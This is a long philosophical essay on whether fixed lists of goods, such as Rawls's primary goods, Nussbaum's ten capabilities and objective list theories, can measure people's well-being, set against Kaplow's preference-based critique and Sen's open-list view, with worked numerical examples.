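A defender of lists might give up on weights and rank people only by dominance, so that whoever has more of every listed good is better off. This is a weak rule, since it doesn't rank two people when one has more income and the other has more free time. Economists Marc Fleurbaey and Alain Trannoy found that even this rule conflicts with respecting people's preferences.

Adler and Decancq call that second idea the Deference Principle. If two possible lives involve the same preferences, the better life is the one with the bundle of goods that those preferences rank higher. It follows that someone who finds two bundles equally good is equally well off with either. Adler and Decancq defend the principle by appealing to autonomy. In their example, a planner who gave Philippe a higher score for a bundle he likes less would be replacing his judgement about his life with her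 own.

Suppose Ann has (5, 5) and Ben has (4, 4), so that by dominance Ann is better off. Ann then moves to (6, 2) and Ben to (7, 3), which each finds exactly as good as what they had before. (In the earlier formulas, $3x + y$ is 20 for both of Ann's bundles, and $x + 3y$ is 16 for both of Ben's.) Ben now has more of both goods, so by dominance he is better off than Ann. But by the other principle, neither is better or worse off than before, so Ann is still better off than Ben. Both can't be true, so we have to give up one of the two principles.

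The conflict can arise whenever people differ in how they trade one good for another, and it can do harm. Suppose a planner approves of any transfer from one person to another who has less of every good, even if a fifth of the transfer is lost on the way. She is also indifferent to any change that everyone is indifferent to.

| | Ann | Ben | Ann's well-being | Ben's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
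| Start | (6, 2) | (7, 3) | 20 | 16 |
| Ben gives 0.25 of each good, and Ann gets 0.2 | (6.2, 2.2) | (6.75, 2.75) | 20.8 | 15 |
| Both move to equally good bundles | (5.2, 5.2) | (3.75, 3.75) | 20.8 | 15 |
| Ann gives 0.25 of each good, and Ben gets 0.2 | (4.95, 4.95) | (3.95, 3.95) | 19.8 | 15.8 |

The planner approves of both transfers and doesn't object to the change between them, yet Ann and Ben both end up worse off than when they began. This happens even though the planner uses no weights and leaves nothing off her list.

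Dominance causes no conflict when it is used only to compare people with the same preferences, but then it only repeats what their preferences already imply. Using a list to decide who is worse off among people with different priorities requires overruling some of those people's judgments about their own lives.

### Preferences adapted to deprivation

Overruling people may be right if their preferences are a poor guide to what is good for them. Sen's poor, ill and contented man is the usual example. Ann could be another, if she cares so little about free time because she has worked long hours since childhood and has learned not to want it. In that case, the swap takes away something she needs, and the 28.5 in the table does not measure her real well-being.

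Kaplow accepts that people can be wrong about what is good for them. He imagines someone on a mountaintop who wants to step forward for a better view, unaware that the ground there will give way. Letting her do so would satisfy her wish but lower her well-being. Kaplow cares about how things actually turn out for the person, so he judges well-being by the preferences she would have if she were rational and fully informed.

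This resolves the mountaintop case but not necessarily Ann's. She may know what an evening off is like and still not want one. Her contentment after the swap may also be real, in which case judging by her experience instead of her choices makes no difference. Adler and Decancq allow for "laundered" preferences, which an analyst has corrected for misinformation and inconsistency, and perhaps for ethically unacceptable content such as sadism. They take no position on how far the laundering should go.

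Kaplow is wary of going further. Writing about proposals to disregard envy and other preferences about other people, he points out that the analyst would have to replace the person's utility function with another. There are infinitely many candidates, and it is unclear why anyone should maximise one that the person doesn't experience. Ann's case raises the same difficulty, because to say what she would want if she had never been overworked, we need some view about how much free time matters in a human life, which is close to what a list of goods provides.

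The reply therefore gives lists a role, but it doesn't justify an index with fixed weights. Suppose we correct for Ann's upbringing and conclude that she should value a unit of income at 1.5 units of free time instead of 3. The swap would still be good for her, and would become bad only if the corrected figure were below about 1.1. Anyone who wants to forbid the swap needs evidence that her preferences are distorted by that much. That evidence would have to come from how people in Ann's position live and what they want once they have had more choice, not from the fact that free time is on a list.

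### Expensive tastes

Rawls's example of a lover of expensive wines raises a different worry, that measuring people by well-being would reward those who are hard to please. Suppose Ben gets only half as much from everything, so that his well-being is $(x + 3y)/2$. After the swap, Ann's well-being is 28.5 and his is 14.25. A planner who wanted them to be equally well off would transfer about four units of income from Ann to Ben, leaving each with a well-being of about 16.3. Ann would then be worse off than she was with equal shares, merely because Ben is harder to satisfy.

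Many people find that unfair, and it is a good reason not to base each person's claim on well-being alone. But Kaplow's argument doesn't depend on that transfer, because the swap alone benefits both people, taking Ben from 10 to 14.25. One can hold that Ann and Ben are each entitled to an equal share of resources, however much or little they enjoy it, and then let them trade. The objection from expensive tastes therefore supports using a list to set people's starting shares, but not to judge their lives after they have traded.

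### Claims that other people can check

Rawls denied that his index measured well-being. He could also reply that citizens must be able to check one another's claims, and nobody can check that Ben's well-being is $x + 3y$.

Kaplow would treat this as a point about what rules a society should adopt, given how people and governments behave, which he distinguishes from what ultimately makes the society better. Rules about keeping promises or following due process can be excellent even if breaking them would occasionally do more good, because people left to judge each case for themselves would often judge badly or selfishly. In this scheme, publicly checkable goods belong to the choice of rules. Kaplow lists an early work by Rawls, from 1955, among the sources of the distinction, but Rawls's mature view is harder to fit into it. Rawls thought that being able to justify institutions to one another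 was part of what made a society just, not only a precaution against error.

In practice the two are closer than the argument suggests. It is as easy to check that Ann and Ben have both agreed to swap as it is to check their incomes. Rawls made citizens responsible for what they do with their fair shares, so his theory doesn't require a government to stop them. His index has more influence when people can't settle a matter by private agreement and a legislature has to choose one rule for everybody, as with the labour laws that raised the worst-off worker's income but reduced her leisure.

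Basic liberties are the only case in which Rawls would clearly refuse an exchange that everyone wants. Suppose every citizen would give up liberty of conscience for a tenth more income. Rawls's principles forbid this because they give liberty priority. Kaplow finds such refusals hard to understand when their defenders appeal to freedom or fairness, since everyone affected would object to the refusal. Here Rawls can answer that liberty of conscience allows people to reconsider their aims, including whatever aim made the extra income attractive. This answer relies on the possibility that they will change their minds, so it would be weaker for a society that had considered the exchange for generations and still wanted the money.

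### Sen and the Pareto principle

Kaplow's first step, the claim that listed goods are mostly means, fits Rawls better than Sen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* presents the approach as an alternative to theories about subjective well-being and theories about means. Its examples of valuable "beings and doings" include having loving relationships, which few people would call a means to something else.

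However, the argument works without that step. Even if $x$ and $y$ were health and friendship, both good in themselves, a common index would go wrong about Ann and Ben in the same way. A capability theorist could avoid the problem by letting the value of a capability depend on how much it would contribute to the particular person's life. Vallentyne argues that the most plausible version of the capability view is identical to a slightly generalised version of the view that justice is about opportunities for well-being. Kaplow's argument poses little threat to such a theory, but the theory no longer uses a fixed index.

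Baujard and Gilardone (2015), in *Sen is not a capability theorist*, dispute that Sen ever proposed replacing utility with capability in the way Kaplow assumes. In their view, the standard reading makes him a formal welfarist about capabilities, who adds them up across society as a utilitarian adds up utilities. If they are right, Kaplow's argument succeeds against a position that many people attribute to Sen but he doesn't hold.

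Sen also rejects the last step. As Kaplow acknowledges, Sen proved in 1970 that the Pareto principle can conflict with a principle protecting individual liberty. Someone who already thinks that people's utilities are not all that matters will not be surprised that this view sometimes ranks a state lower even though everyone is better off in it.

Kaplow tries to make that position uncomfortable with a series of imaginary societies. In a society of one person, there seems to be no reason to sacrifice her well-being to a principle. In a society of many people in identical positions, whatever is good for one is good for all, so following a non-welfarist principle would sometimes harm everyone and benefit nobody. He quotes the philosopher Peter Singer: "how can something matter if it does not matter to anyone". Kaplow also defines well-being broadly, to include sympathy, fulfilment, the enjoyment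 of art and anything else that affects a person's own mind, so the definition leaves out hardly anything that people care about.

This argument is persuasive when people are good judges of their own well-being. It is much less persuasive for a society in which propaganda has made everyone content with being poor and ill. If their well-being depends only on contentment, a policy that made them slightly more content and slightly sicker would make everyone better off, and the Pareto principle would recommend it. Sen could reasonably reply that losing their health makes them worse off whether or not they mind. So the Pareto principle is only as convincing as the account of well-being used with it. Defenders of fixed lists can use this point, but only for goods on which they have reason to distrust people's own judgement. They have no such reason when two adults who understand their jobs want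 to swap shifts.

### Why a planner might still use a list

Kaplow concedes that theories based on means have some appeal, but he thinks the reasons are instrumental. His book treats non-welfarist principles in general as possible proxies for well-being. If a policy violates one, that may be a sign that something is reducing well-being, and it is worth finding out what. Once the analyst has found the connection, she should judge the policy by its effect on well-being.

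Much of the instrumental case rests on officials' limited knowledge of individuals. Dworkin (1981), in *What is Equality?*, observes that an official who wants to make people equally well off, but knows nothing about their tastes and handicaps, may sensibly just equalise their incomes. He adds that officials often know enough to make general adjustments, such as special tax allowances. Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert describe a growing aversion to income-based measures of well-being, which critics accuse of "resource fetishism", but grant that such measures are practical and give a definite number.

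Suppose a planner knows that one of two people is like Ann and the other like Ben, but can't tell which is which. If she gives (9.5, 0) to one and (0, 9.5) to the other, each has a well-being of 28.5 if she guesses right and 9.5 if she guesses wrong. With even odds the average is 19, slightly less than the 20 that each would have with (5, 5). She does better to give them equal shares unless she can guess right more than about 55 per cent of the time. She does better still if she gives them equal shares and lets them swap, because they know which of them is which. People can't swap some goods, such as health, so for those she has to find out what each of them needs.

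## Capabilities with an open list and with a fixed one

To find out what each person needs, a planner has to know what that person can do with what she already has. Sen thought this should be the measure of advantage, in place of Rawls's primary goods. The planner works out what a person could do and be with her resources, and judges her situation by that range of possibilities, whichever of them she chooses.

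### From resources to a set of options

Suppose Clara and Dina each have 60 dollars a month to spend after paying for rent and groceries. Both like going into town and having friends round for dinner. A dinner costs either of them 5 dollars. Clara takes the bus into town and back for 2 dollars, but Dina uses a wheelchair, the buses have no ramps, and she pays 10 dollars for taxis. If $t$ is the number of trips, $m$ is the number of dinners and $c_i$ is the cost of a trip for person $i$, the combinations open to each of them are

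$$Q_i = \{(t, m) : c_i\,t + 5m \le 60\}$$

$Q_i$ is the person's *capability set*, which contains every combination of functionings she could achieve. A planner who compared Clara's and Dina's incomes would see no difference, but if each hosts eight dinners, Clara can still make ten trips and Dina can make only two.

The cost of a trip reflects a *conversion factor*, which is anything that affects how much a person can do or be with a given resource. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, groups these factors under four headings:

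- the person's own body and mind, including disability and proneness to illness
- what the community provides, such as public health care or helpful neighbours
- the environment, including the climate, epidemics and local crime
- the person's position relative to others (Adam Smith observed that the clothes people need "to appear in public without shame" depend on what everyone else wears)

If the city fitted ramps to its buses, Dina's trips would cost 2 dollars and her capability set would match Clara's, although her income would not change.

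Clara keeps her whole capability set even if she stays at home all month. Sen's example is Gandhi, who fasted in protest against British rule in India. Gandhi was as badly nourished as a famine victim, but he could have eaten.

These differences affect who counts as poor. Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, describes a study in which Caterina Ruggeri Laderchi used a Chilean household survey to see whether income could stand in for basic education, health and nutrition. Income by itself did not significantly predict shortfalls in health, schooling or child nutrition. Its role depended on other features of the person, household and region.

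Capability sets are harder to compare than incomes. Clara could choose any combination open to Dina, so Clara clearly has more opportunity. But if Dina lived next to a cheap market and could give a dinner for 4 dollars, she could host 15 a month, while Clara could host 12. Neither set would then contain the other, and someone would have to judge how much trips matter compared with dinners.

Capability sets are also hard to observe, because surveys mostly record what people did rather than what they could have done. Robeyns (2003), in *Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality*, argues that researchers who compare groups can take unequal achievements as a sign of unequal capabilities. That is reasonable for large groups, in which individual tastes tend to average out, but it would fail for an individual like Gandhi, who chose to go without food when he fasted.

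### Whether opportunities protect unlisted goods

Measuring opportunities gives unlisted goods some protection. The planner who paid Ben to move to a distant city was maximising what he earned. If she had been maximising his opportunity to earn, her index would have risen as soon as he received the offer. She would have gained nothing more by getting him to accept it, and he could have stayed near his friends. People can also use income, health and free time for things no planner has thought of, such as singing in a choir.

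But this protects only Ben's use of his options, and the planner still decides which options he has. Suppose his town has one hall, where a choir meets in the evenings. A planner who maximises opportunities for work turns it into a training centre that opens every night. Nobody has to enrol, but the choir has nowhere to sing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument applies to opportunities as it did to achievements, because job training and singing need the same hall. Friendship also depends on other people's choices. If half of Ben's friends take jobs in distant cities, he loses them even though he turned down his own offer.

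The planner might try to avoid omissions by counting every opportunity. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, doubts that this is coherent, because some freedoms limit others. A company's freedom to pollute reduces everyone else's freedom to enjoy clean air. Rich donors' freedom to give large sums to political campaigns makes other people's votes worth less. Other freedoms are trivial, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet. So measuring opportunities still requires someone to decide which ones go on the list. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this choice the "metric" of a capability theory of justice, which also needs a rule for distributing the capabilities it counts.

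Sen adds that no list of capabilities could include everything that matters. If officials order a woman to go out for the evening, they violate her freedom even if she was about to go out anyway. She still does what she wanted, so the violation lies mainly in the process.

Sen gives a harsher example involving health. Women tend to live longer than men when both receive the same care. A planner who cared only about giving everyone an equal capability to live long could therefore argue for giving men more medical attention than women with the same illness. Sen thinks this would violate an important requirement of fair process, and that such requirements can sensibly override the aim of equal capability. Adding more capabilities to the planner's list would not correct the mistake.

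### Sen's reasons for leaving the list open

In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) explained why he was disinclined to supply a list of his own, and compared a "fixed and final" list, meant for every purpose, to a mausoleum. He set out his reasons more fully the next year. To leave a capability off such a list, he wrote, is to give it a weight of zero in every exercise, whatever its purpose and whatever the social conditions. The planner's index gave friendship a weight of zero for one purpose in one place, while a final list that omitted friendship would do so permanently and for all purposes.

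His first reason is that people use lists for different purposes. When the economist Mahbub ul Haq asked Sen in 1989 to help develop a general index for assessing countries, he agreed to a very short list of items that statisticians could calculate from available figures. That list became the basis of the Human Development Index. Someone who wanted to specify basic human rights would need a different list.

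Social conditions also change. When India became independent in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on elementary education and basic health, without worrying much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. Sen thinks access to the web has become a very important capability for all Indians since the internet spread.

His remaining reason is that public discussion can improve people's understanding of what matters even when conditions stay the same. He credits feminist economists with showing the importance of freedoms that others had recognized only vaguely or not at all, such as freedom from fixed family roles.

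The internet example is the easiest to answer, because a list with abstract headings could cover web access under free expression or education without any change. Abstract headings help less with family roles. A legislator working from the heading "freedom of movement" will not think of a wife who can't leave the house until she has cooked for six people, unless someone has already pointed out that this is a restriction.

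Sen objected to theorists fixing a list of capabilities for all time without public discussion, but he did not object to lists themselves. He often mentioned the ability to be well nourished, avoid disease, move around, get an education and take part in public life, and he expected some basic capabilities to appear on every list.

Sen also rejected ranking the items in a strict order. If nourishment always came before shelter, the smallest improvement in people's diets would outweigh any number of new houses. Food should come first when people are dying of hunger, but shelter may deserve more weight when they are well fed and sleep in the open. The weights therefore have to change with circumstances, and Sen saw the need to discuss them openly as an advantage of his approach.

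### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Nussbaum thinks that a theory of justice needs more content than this. Her list, in the 2003 version, has ten headings:

1. Life: living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: good health, including reproductive health, with enough food and adequate shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safety from assault, and choice in sex and reproduction.
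4. Senses, imagination and thought: using one's mind in ways that education develops and free expression protects.
5. Emotions: loving, grieving and feeling justified anger, without fear blighting one's development.
6. Practical reason: forming a view of what is good and planning one's own life.
7. Affiliation: living with and caring about other people, and having the social conditions for self-respect.
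8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, holding property, and seeking work on equal terms with others.

Each capability on Nussbaum's list has a threshold, and a society that does not bring all its citizens up to every threshold falls short of full justice, however rich it is. A government cannot make up for neglecting one capability by providing more of another. Nussbaum allows temporary priorities in practice, but she holds that a society treats its citizens unjustly if it neglects one capability to promote the others.

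Friendship, which the planner's table left out, fits under emotions and affiliation on Nussbaum's list. Crocker (2008), in *Evaluating Functionings and Capabilities*, mentions other goods that critics might find missing, such as raising children, being religious and doing meaningful work. The list covers parts of these, since it includes protection for religious observance and being able to work "as a human being". Crocker also doubts that Nussbaum has derived the list from human dignity, its stated basis. She does not show, for example, why beings with dignity must have opportunities to play. If he is right, the idea of dignity can't be used to check whether the list is complete.

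Nussbaum calls her list open-ended and has changed it. Crocker reports that Nussbaum gave more emphasis to bodily integrity, property, employment and freedom from humiliation after discussions in India, especially with women's groups.

Nussbaum has also changed her mind about the threshold for free speech. In 2003 she thought nations could reasonably set different limits, and suggested that a rule suited to Germany might be too restrictive for the United States. She withdrew this view in *Aspiration and the Capabilities List* (2015), a conference paper, after a struggle in India over Wendy Doniger's book *The Hindus*. She had come to think that censors would abuse any exception based on a country's history, and now wanted a high threshold for speech, religion and association that varied very little between countries. Her list is therefore open to revision, but a revision can leave later legislatures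 less room to set their own limits.

### What a threshold leaves over

If a government has 100 units of resources and guarantees everyone a threshold level of four goods, the amount left for everything else depends on how many units it takes to bring everyone up to those thresholds.

| Cost of each guarantee | Cost of all four | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60 | 40 |
| 20 | 80 | 20 |
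| 25 | 100 | 0 |
| 27.5 | 110 | −10 |

If each of the four listed goods needs 15 units to reach its threshold, the government has 40 of its 100 units left over. It could leave them with its citizens, who might spend some on choirs and card clubs, or it could pay for a new hall. It could also spend all 40 on raising the listed goods far above their thresholds without breaking any guarantee, because the list doesn't reserve anything for unlisted goods. The thresholds don't require this, but a government that maximised an index of the four goods would have to spend all 100 units on them.

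If the guarantees cost 110 units, nothing is left over. Suppose the government had been spending 20 units on parks and festivals, which left the guarantees 30 units short. It could reduce the shortfall to 10 by closing the parks and cancelling the festivals. If only the listed goods are matters of justice, it has a strong reason to do so. Until a society has met every threshold, the thresholds can give it nearly as much reason to cut unlisted goods as a maximand would.

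Nussbaum's thresholds are likely to be expensive. She wants each nation to set its own, but to set them high, and she says that no nation fully meets the demands of her list. The costs also depend on conversion factors. If one of the four goods is mobility, and many citizens need adapted transport, securing it might cost 45 units instead of 15, which would raise the total from 60 to 90. For a few people, no amount of money would secure some of the capabilities. Crocker's example is political control for someone with advanced dementia. A government that kept spending until such a person reached the threshold would have no money left for anything else.

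A government in this position has to set priorities among the guarantees, as Nussbaum allows. To decide which should fall short, and by how much, it needs something like the changing weights Sen described. The rule against trading one capability for another doesn't supply those weights. Under the rule, though, officials can't present a gain in one capability as full compensation for a failure in another.

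The guarantees may also cost less together than separately. India's Supreme Court ordered schools to serve a midday meal with minimum calories and protein. The meals also gave parents a reason to send their children to school instead of out to work. If a programme like this served two of the four goods and saved 15 units, the guarantees would cost 95 units instead of 110. Nussbaum says that governments choosing between two ways to promote a capability should prefer the one that also promotes others.

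To show the danger of pursuing one goal at a time, Nussbaum describes an experiment by Dietrich Dörner in which well-meaning people tried to improve a model of a developing society. They typically tackled one serious problem, such as malaria, without considering what insecticides would do to farming or how a growing population would use up resources. After a few simulated generations, the society was worse off than at the start. She concludes that planners should keep the whole set of goals in view. This is good advice, and it favours a list of ten goals over a list of three. But Dörner's participants did damage through effects they hadn't thought about, and a planner with ten goals can still overlook harm to a good that isn't on the list.

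### Procedures for choosing a list

Some writers have looked for a position between Sen's refusal to fix a list and Nussbaum's list. Robeyns rejects a definitive list but offers a procedure, with five criteria, for drawing up a list for a particular purpose. She used it to select capabilities for studying gender inequality in Western societies. She found that women were worse off than men on some dimensions, better off on a few and about the same on others.

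One of Robeyns's criteria is especially useful for spotting omitted goods. Robeyns proposes that anyone who wants a list for measurement or policy should first draw up an ideal list, regardless of what data exist, and then cut it down to what is feasible. The United Nations mostly skipped the first stage when it limited the Millennium Development Goals to targets with agreed indicators and robust data. With an ideal list as well, officials would at least have had a record of what they were leaving out. Robeyns also asks that the list include every important element, which is sensible, but people who try to do this can still overlook something.

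The philosopher Rutger Claassen defends Nussbaum's approach in *Making Capability Lists* (2011). He separates two reasons a philosopher might have for not writing a list, a political one, that citizens ought to decide, and one about knowledge, that the philosopher may not know what belongs on it. He argues that Sen can't avoid philosophical theory by leaving the choice to democratic debate, because Sen still needs at least a theory of democracy, for instance to settle who may take part and what makes a debate fair.

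Claassen also denies that a philosopher who proposes a list bypasses the democratic process. This seems right as long as the list is only a proposal that voters can ignore. It is less clear once the list is in a constitution and judges can use it to overrule a later majority, which is roughly the role Nussbaum has in mind. Crocker would rather use her list to prompt public debate about constitutional principles than have nations enact it directly.

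Philosophers can learn from public debates and empirical research before they write a list. Claassen recognises the value of this but thinks it may, ironically, expose them to more political criticism, perhaps because a philosopher who claims to have listened to the public seems to be speaking on its behalf. Byskov (2017), in *Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities*, replies that defenders of the philosophical position overestimate how much theory the task needs. He would instead look for ways philosophy can strengthen democratic processes.

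### When a planner acts on an open list

A list that citizens can change at any time is still fixed when somebody acts on it. Once a parliament has passed a budget, officials work with the capabilities that the budget covers. If they maximise those, they have no more reason to protect the capabilities it omits than if a philosopher had fixed the list permanently.

Suppose a village council holds an open debate about how to spend its money, but only men speak. They choose better roads, irrigation and paid work. Nobody mentions that the women walk an hour to fetch water from a spring. The planner, told to do as much as possible for the three listed goods, pipes the spring water to the fields. The women now walk two hours to another spring. They may get water added to the list at the next meeting, but by then the farmers depend on the pipe.

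Nussbaum is thinking of cases like this when she objects to letting each society write its own list. Many traditional ideas of justice have treated women as second-class citizens, if as citizens at all, and have ignored issues such as sexual harassment and public support for the care of children and elderly people. Using her list, an outsider could have asked the council about women's health and physical safety, whether or not anyone at the meeting raised them.

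Sen could reply that the council's debate didn't meet his standard, which is open discussion with wide access to information. He denies that a claim fails merely because people in a repressive society don't take it seriously. He also wants views from outside and, following Adam Smith, thinks people should examine their own practices as if from a distance. Outside critics often make the same points as dissidents whom the authorities at home have silenced.

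This answers the objection in principle, because the women's silence would show that the discussion had been defective. It helps the planner less in practice, since she has to act on the results of actual debates. Even an excellent debate can miss the goods of young children and people with severe dementia, who can't argue for themselves and depend on others to notice those goods and speak up. Nussbaum's experience in India suggests that people who write lists have the same problem, since she changed the emphasis of hers after listening to women whose lives were unlike her own.

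An open list also needs some fixed points for the debate to work, because people who are starving, uneducated or afraid to speak can't take part on equal terms. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that Sen relies on a form of perfectionism, the view that a state may promote a particular idea of the good life. Sen assumes that public deliberation is valuable, although no public deliberation established this. He also assumes that people should choose their values autonomously rather than by following tradition, authority or religion. A community that wanted its elders to choose the capabilities would not be following his procedure. These assumptions commit Sen to much less than a list of ten goods would, but some people still reject them.

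### Paternalism

A government that guarantees everyone ten capabilities will provide some people with capabilities they don't want. Critics therefore accuse Nussbaum of paternalism, meaning that she would let the state decide what is good for people.

Nussbaum's main reply is that the state should aim at capability and leave functioning to the individual. For example, the Amish, a religious community in the United States, believe it is wrong to take part in politics. Compulsory voting would violate their beliefs, but she thinks they can still support everyone's right to vote. She also lets each nation specify the headings in its own way, and her list includes the liberties that let people live differently. Because the list is short, she says, people have plenty of room to value other things. She recommends the list to all nations, but accepts military or economic sanctions only in response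 to very grave crimes.

The reply works well against the charge that the state would force people to live in approved ways, but it doesn't remove the cost of providing the options. In the example with four guarantees, each cost 15 units whether or not anyone used it. If every citizen would rather have the 15 units in cash than one of the guarantees, Kaplow's objection applies, since the government could make everyone better off by their own standards by dropping that guarantee.

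Nussbaum accepts that how much people would pay for something may not match its importance to justice. A motorcyclist might pay a lot to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote, but she regards only the vote as a fundamental entitlement. She distrusts existing preferences partly because people adapt them to unjust conditions, as women with few rights have often done. This argument supports guaranteeing the vote more strongly than it supports guaranteeing play. A woman who has never been able to vote may well undervalue it, but there is less reason to doubt a hard-working adult who says she has had enough recreation.

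Officials with targets to meet can also lose sight of the distinction between capability and functioning. Votes are easier to count than people who were able to vote and chose not to. If a government judged its local officials by turnout, they would have a reason to press everyone to vote, including Amish people who choose not to. To avoid this, the government would have to measure obstacles to voting, such as the distance to the polling station or threats of violence against women who leave home.

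With children, the state sometimes requires the functioning itself. India made primary and secondary education compulsory, and Nussbaum supports its decision to make such education an enforceable constitutional right. The usual justification for compulsory education is that a child who never learns to read will have fewer capabilities as an adult.

### Whether an open list gives any guidance

Nussbaum's main complaint is that Sen's position is too vague. If a theory said only that all citizens were entitled to freedom, understood as capability, nobody could use it to tell whether a society was just. At a public discussion in Bielefeld in 2001, Sen answered that freedom is always good in itself, though people can use it badly. He compared it to male strength, which is good even though some men use it to beat women. Nussbaum objected that some freedoms are unjust by definition. An employer's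 freedom to discriminate by race, for example, is unjust even before anyone uses it.

She is right that a planner who tried to maximise freedom in general would get no usable instructions. But Sen's approach gives some guidance even without a list. Crocker points out that by choosing to assess capabilities, Sen had already rejected national income, primary goods and happiness as adequate measures of how well people are doing. An official who accepted this would know to ask whether Dina could get into town, not only how much money she had. Beyond that, Sen expected the people concerned to draw up a list that suited their purpose.

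The official's need for guidance depends on the task. A researcher comparing living standards in two countries can publish results for several lists and let readers argue about them. A judge deciding whether the state has wronged a citizen needs to know which entitlements the citizen has on that day. Sen called Nussbaum's use of a given list for minimal rights against deprivation "extremely useful", but he objected to using the same list for every other purpose.

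## Complete lists of goods and people's own preferences

Nussbaum's list covers what a government owes its citizens, so it can leave out goods that matter in people's lives but aren't entitlements. Other philosophers have tried to name everything that is good for a person for its own sake. In 1984 Derek Parfit gave the name *objective list theory* to the view that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. He contrasted it with hedonism, which holds that only pleasure is good for us, and with desire theories, which hold that our lives go well to the extent that we get what we want.

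A list of the goods that make up well-being has to be complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that a list with only friendship and pleasure is mistaken if knowledge also makes people better off. Income is on none of the lists below because it is only a means to well-being.

### Four lists compared

Adler and Decancq collect several such lists, including those of the philosophers John Finnis, James Griffin and George Sher. *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher, 2013) contains a fourth. The table sorts the goods on these lists under rough common headings.

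| | Finnis | Griffin | Fletcher | Sher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | sociability | deep personal relations | friendship | having children and being a good parent |
| Knowledge | knowledge | understanding | – | knowledge |
| Pleasure | – | enjoyment | pleasure, happiness | – |
| Achievement | – | accomplishment | achievement | development of abilities |
| Beauty | aesthetic experience | – | – | awareness of true beauty |
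| Character and choice | practical reasonableness | autonomy | virtue, self-respect | moral goodness, rational activity |
| Life and body | life | physical integrity | – | – |
| Other | play, religion | – | – | – |

Each philosopher's list includes something the others leave out. Only Finnis lists play and religion, only Griffin lists physical integrity, and only Fletcher lists self-respect. Only Sher lists having children, but he omits pleasure and friendship. A planner who maximised the goods on Sher's list would have little more reason to protect Ben's friendships than the planner who scored only income, health and leisure, unless she counted friendship as part of moral goodness.

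Some of these differences are only about how to sort the same goods. Fletcher suggests that knowledge may not need its own heading. He argues that when knowing something seems good for a person, she has usually achieved a goal she set herself or exercised an intellectual virtue. Both are already on his list, so adding knowledge would count the same benefit twice.

But sorting can't explain every difference. Suppose a woman finds a letter in an attic and learns why her grandparents left their country. She wasn't trying to find out, and it took no skill. If knowing this makes her life better, apart from any pleasure she takes in it, Griffin's list covers that benefit and Fletcher's doesn't.

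### Whether the lists are arbitrary

A critic might suspect that each philosopher just lists the things he happens to admire. Fletcher replies that every theory of well-being must leave something unexplained. A hedonist can't easily say why pleasure, and only pleasure, is good for us, and a desire theorist can't easily say why getting what we want is good for us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that all these theories rest on reflective judgement, which can be mistaken but which argument can improve.

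Some theorists choose the goods by a principle, such as whether they perfect human nature or meet a basic need. But people are likely to disagree again about what human nature is or which needs are basic. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, argues that the goods need not share an underlying feature.

Fletcher also describes how to test a list. To look for a missing good, we imagine two people who have the same amounts of everything on the list, then give one of them the candidate good as well. If she seems better off, that is some evidence that the good belongs on the list. To look for a good that should come off, we give one person more of a listed good and ask whether it makes any difference to her well-being.

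Autonomy isn't on Fletcher's list. Suppose two women are equally good at their jobs, equally happy and equally proud of what they do, but one chose her work and the other's family chose it for her. Many people would say that the first has the better life. But they might be assuming that the second woman secretly resents her family, which the example rules out. Fletcher treats such judgements as evidence, but thinks that other explanations for them can defeat it. He acknowledges that he hasn't run the tests for autonomy, aesthetic appreciation, love or freedom.

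If the lists only reflected each philosopher's own preferences, we would expect them to overlap less. *The Elements of Well-Being* lists pleasure, knowledge of important matters, friendship, significant achievement and autonomy, and Rice's examples are almost the same. Relationships of some kind appear on all six lists, and knowledge or understanding on five. This overlap is some evidence that the philosophers are describing the same thing imperfectly, but the evidence is weak because they read one another and share much of their culture.

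The overlap between the listed goods and what people want doesn't show that the goods are objective either. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, points out that virtually everyone wants knowledge and friendship. A desire theorist can therefore say that these things look like universal goods because nearly everybody desires them, and that they wouldn't benefit someone who truly had no interest in them.

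Fletcher has a partial answer to this last point. All six of his goods involve some positive attitude. Nobody can have a friend without caring about him, for example, or achieve a goal without aiming at it. So nobody can score highly on Fletcher's list for a life she is indifferent to. But the list doesn't determine how much friendship should count for someone who cares about it twice as much as her neighbour does.

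### A complete theory and a complete list

Fletcher's tests can detect a missing good only after somebody has thought of it, so a list could pass every test anyone has devised and still be incomplete. That is a problem for the list, but not necessarily for the theory behind it.

Fletcher distinguishes theories that list what is good for people from theories that explain why those things are good for them. He compares the Ten Commandments, which list wrong actions, with the theory that actions are wrong because God forbids them. That theory is complete in one sentence, even if nobody knows everything that God forbids. Similarly, "whatever perfects human nature is good for us" could be a complete theory of well-being, although nobody has written down all the goods it implies. And someone who believes that there is a true list of goods can let an opponent persuade her to add knowledge to her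 version without giving up that belief.

A philosopher can use this defence but a planner cannot, because anything that acts on a list follows only the written version. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot maximised the attributes that the human had written down, and it would have done the same if she had believed in a complete theory.

Even a list that named every good wouldn't be enough to act on. Fletcher says that his list, which doesn't include pain, covers only the positive side of well-being and so is half of a theory. The medical rubrics for training language models had a similar gap, because they hardly penalised harm.

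A list of goods also has no weights. Heathwood notes that a complete theory would have to specify how the goods on it compare. Adler and Decancq looked for principles for weighting goods in the literature on objective goods and capabilities, but found no ready-made theory. They suggest that the person making the assessment could use her own considered ranking of different lives. The OECD's Better Life Index website offers something similar, letting visitors set the importance of eleven attributes and see how countries compare. This at least makes clear whose judgement the weights express, though visitors can only weight attributes that somebody else selected.

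### Goods that nothing else can replace

Some philosophers would say that looking for weights is a mistake, because no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. This claim can mean several things, with different consequences for an index.

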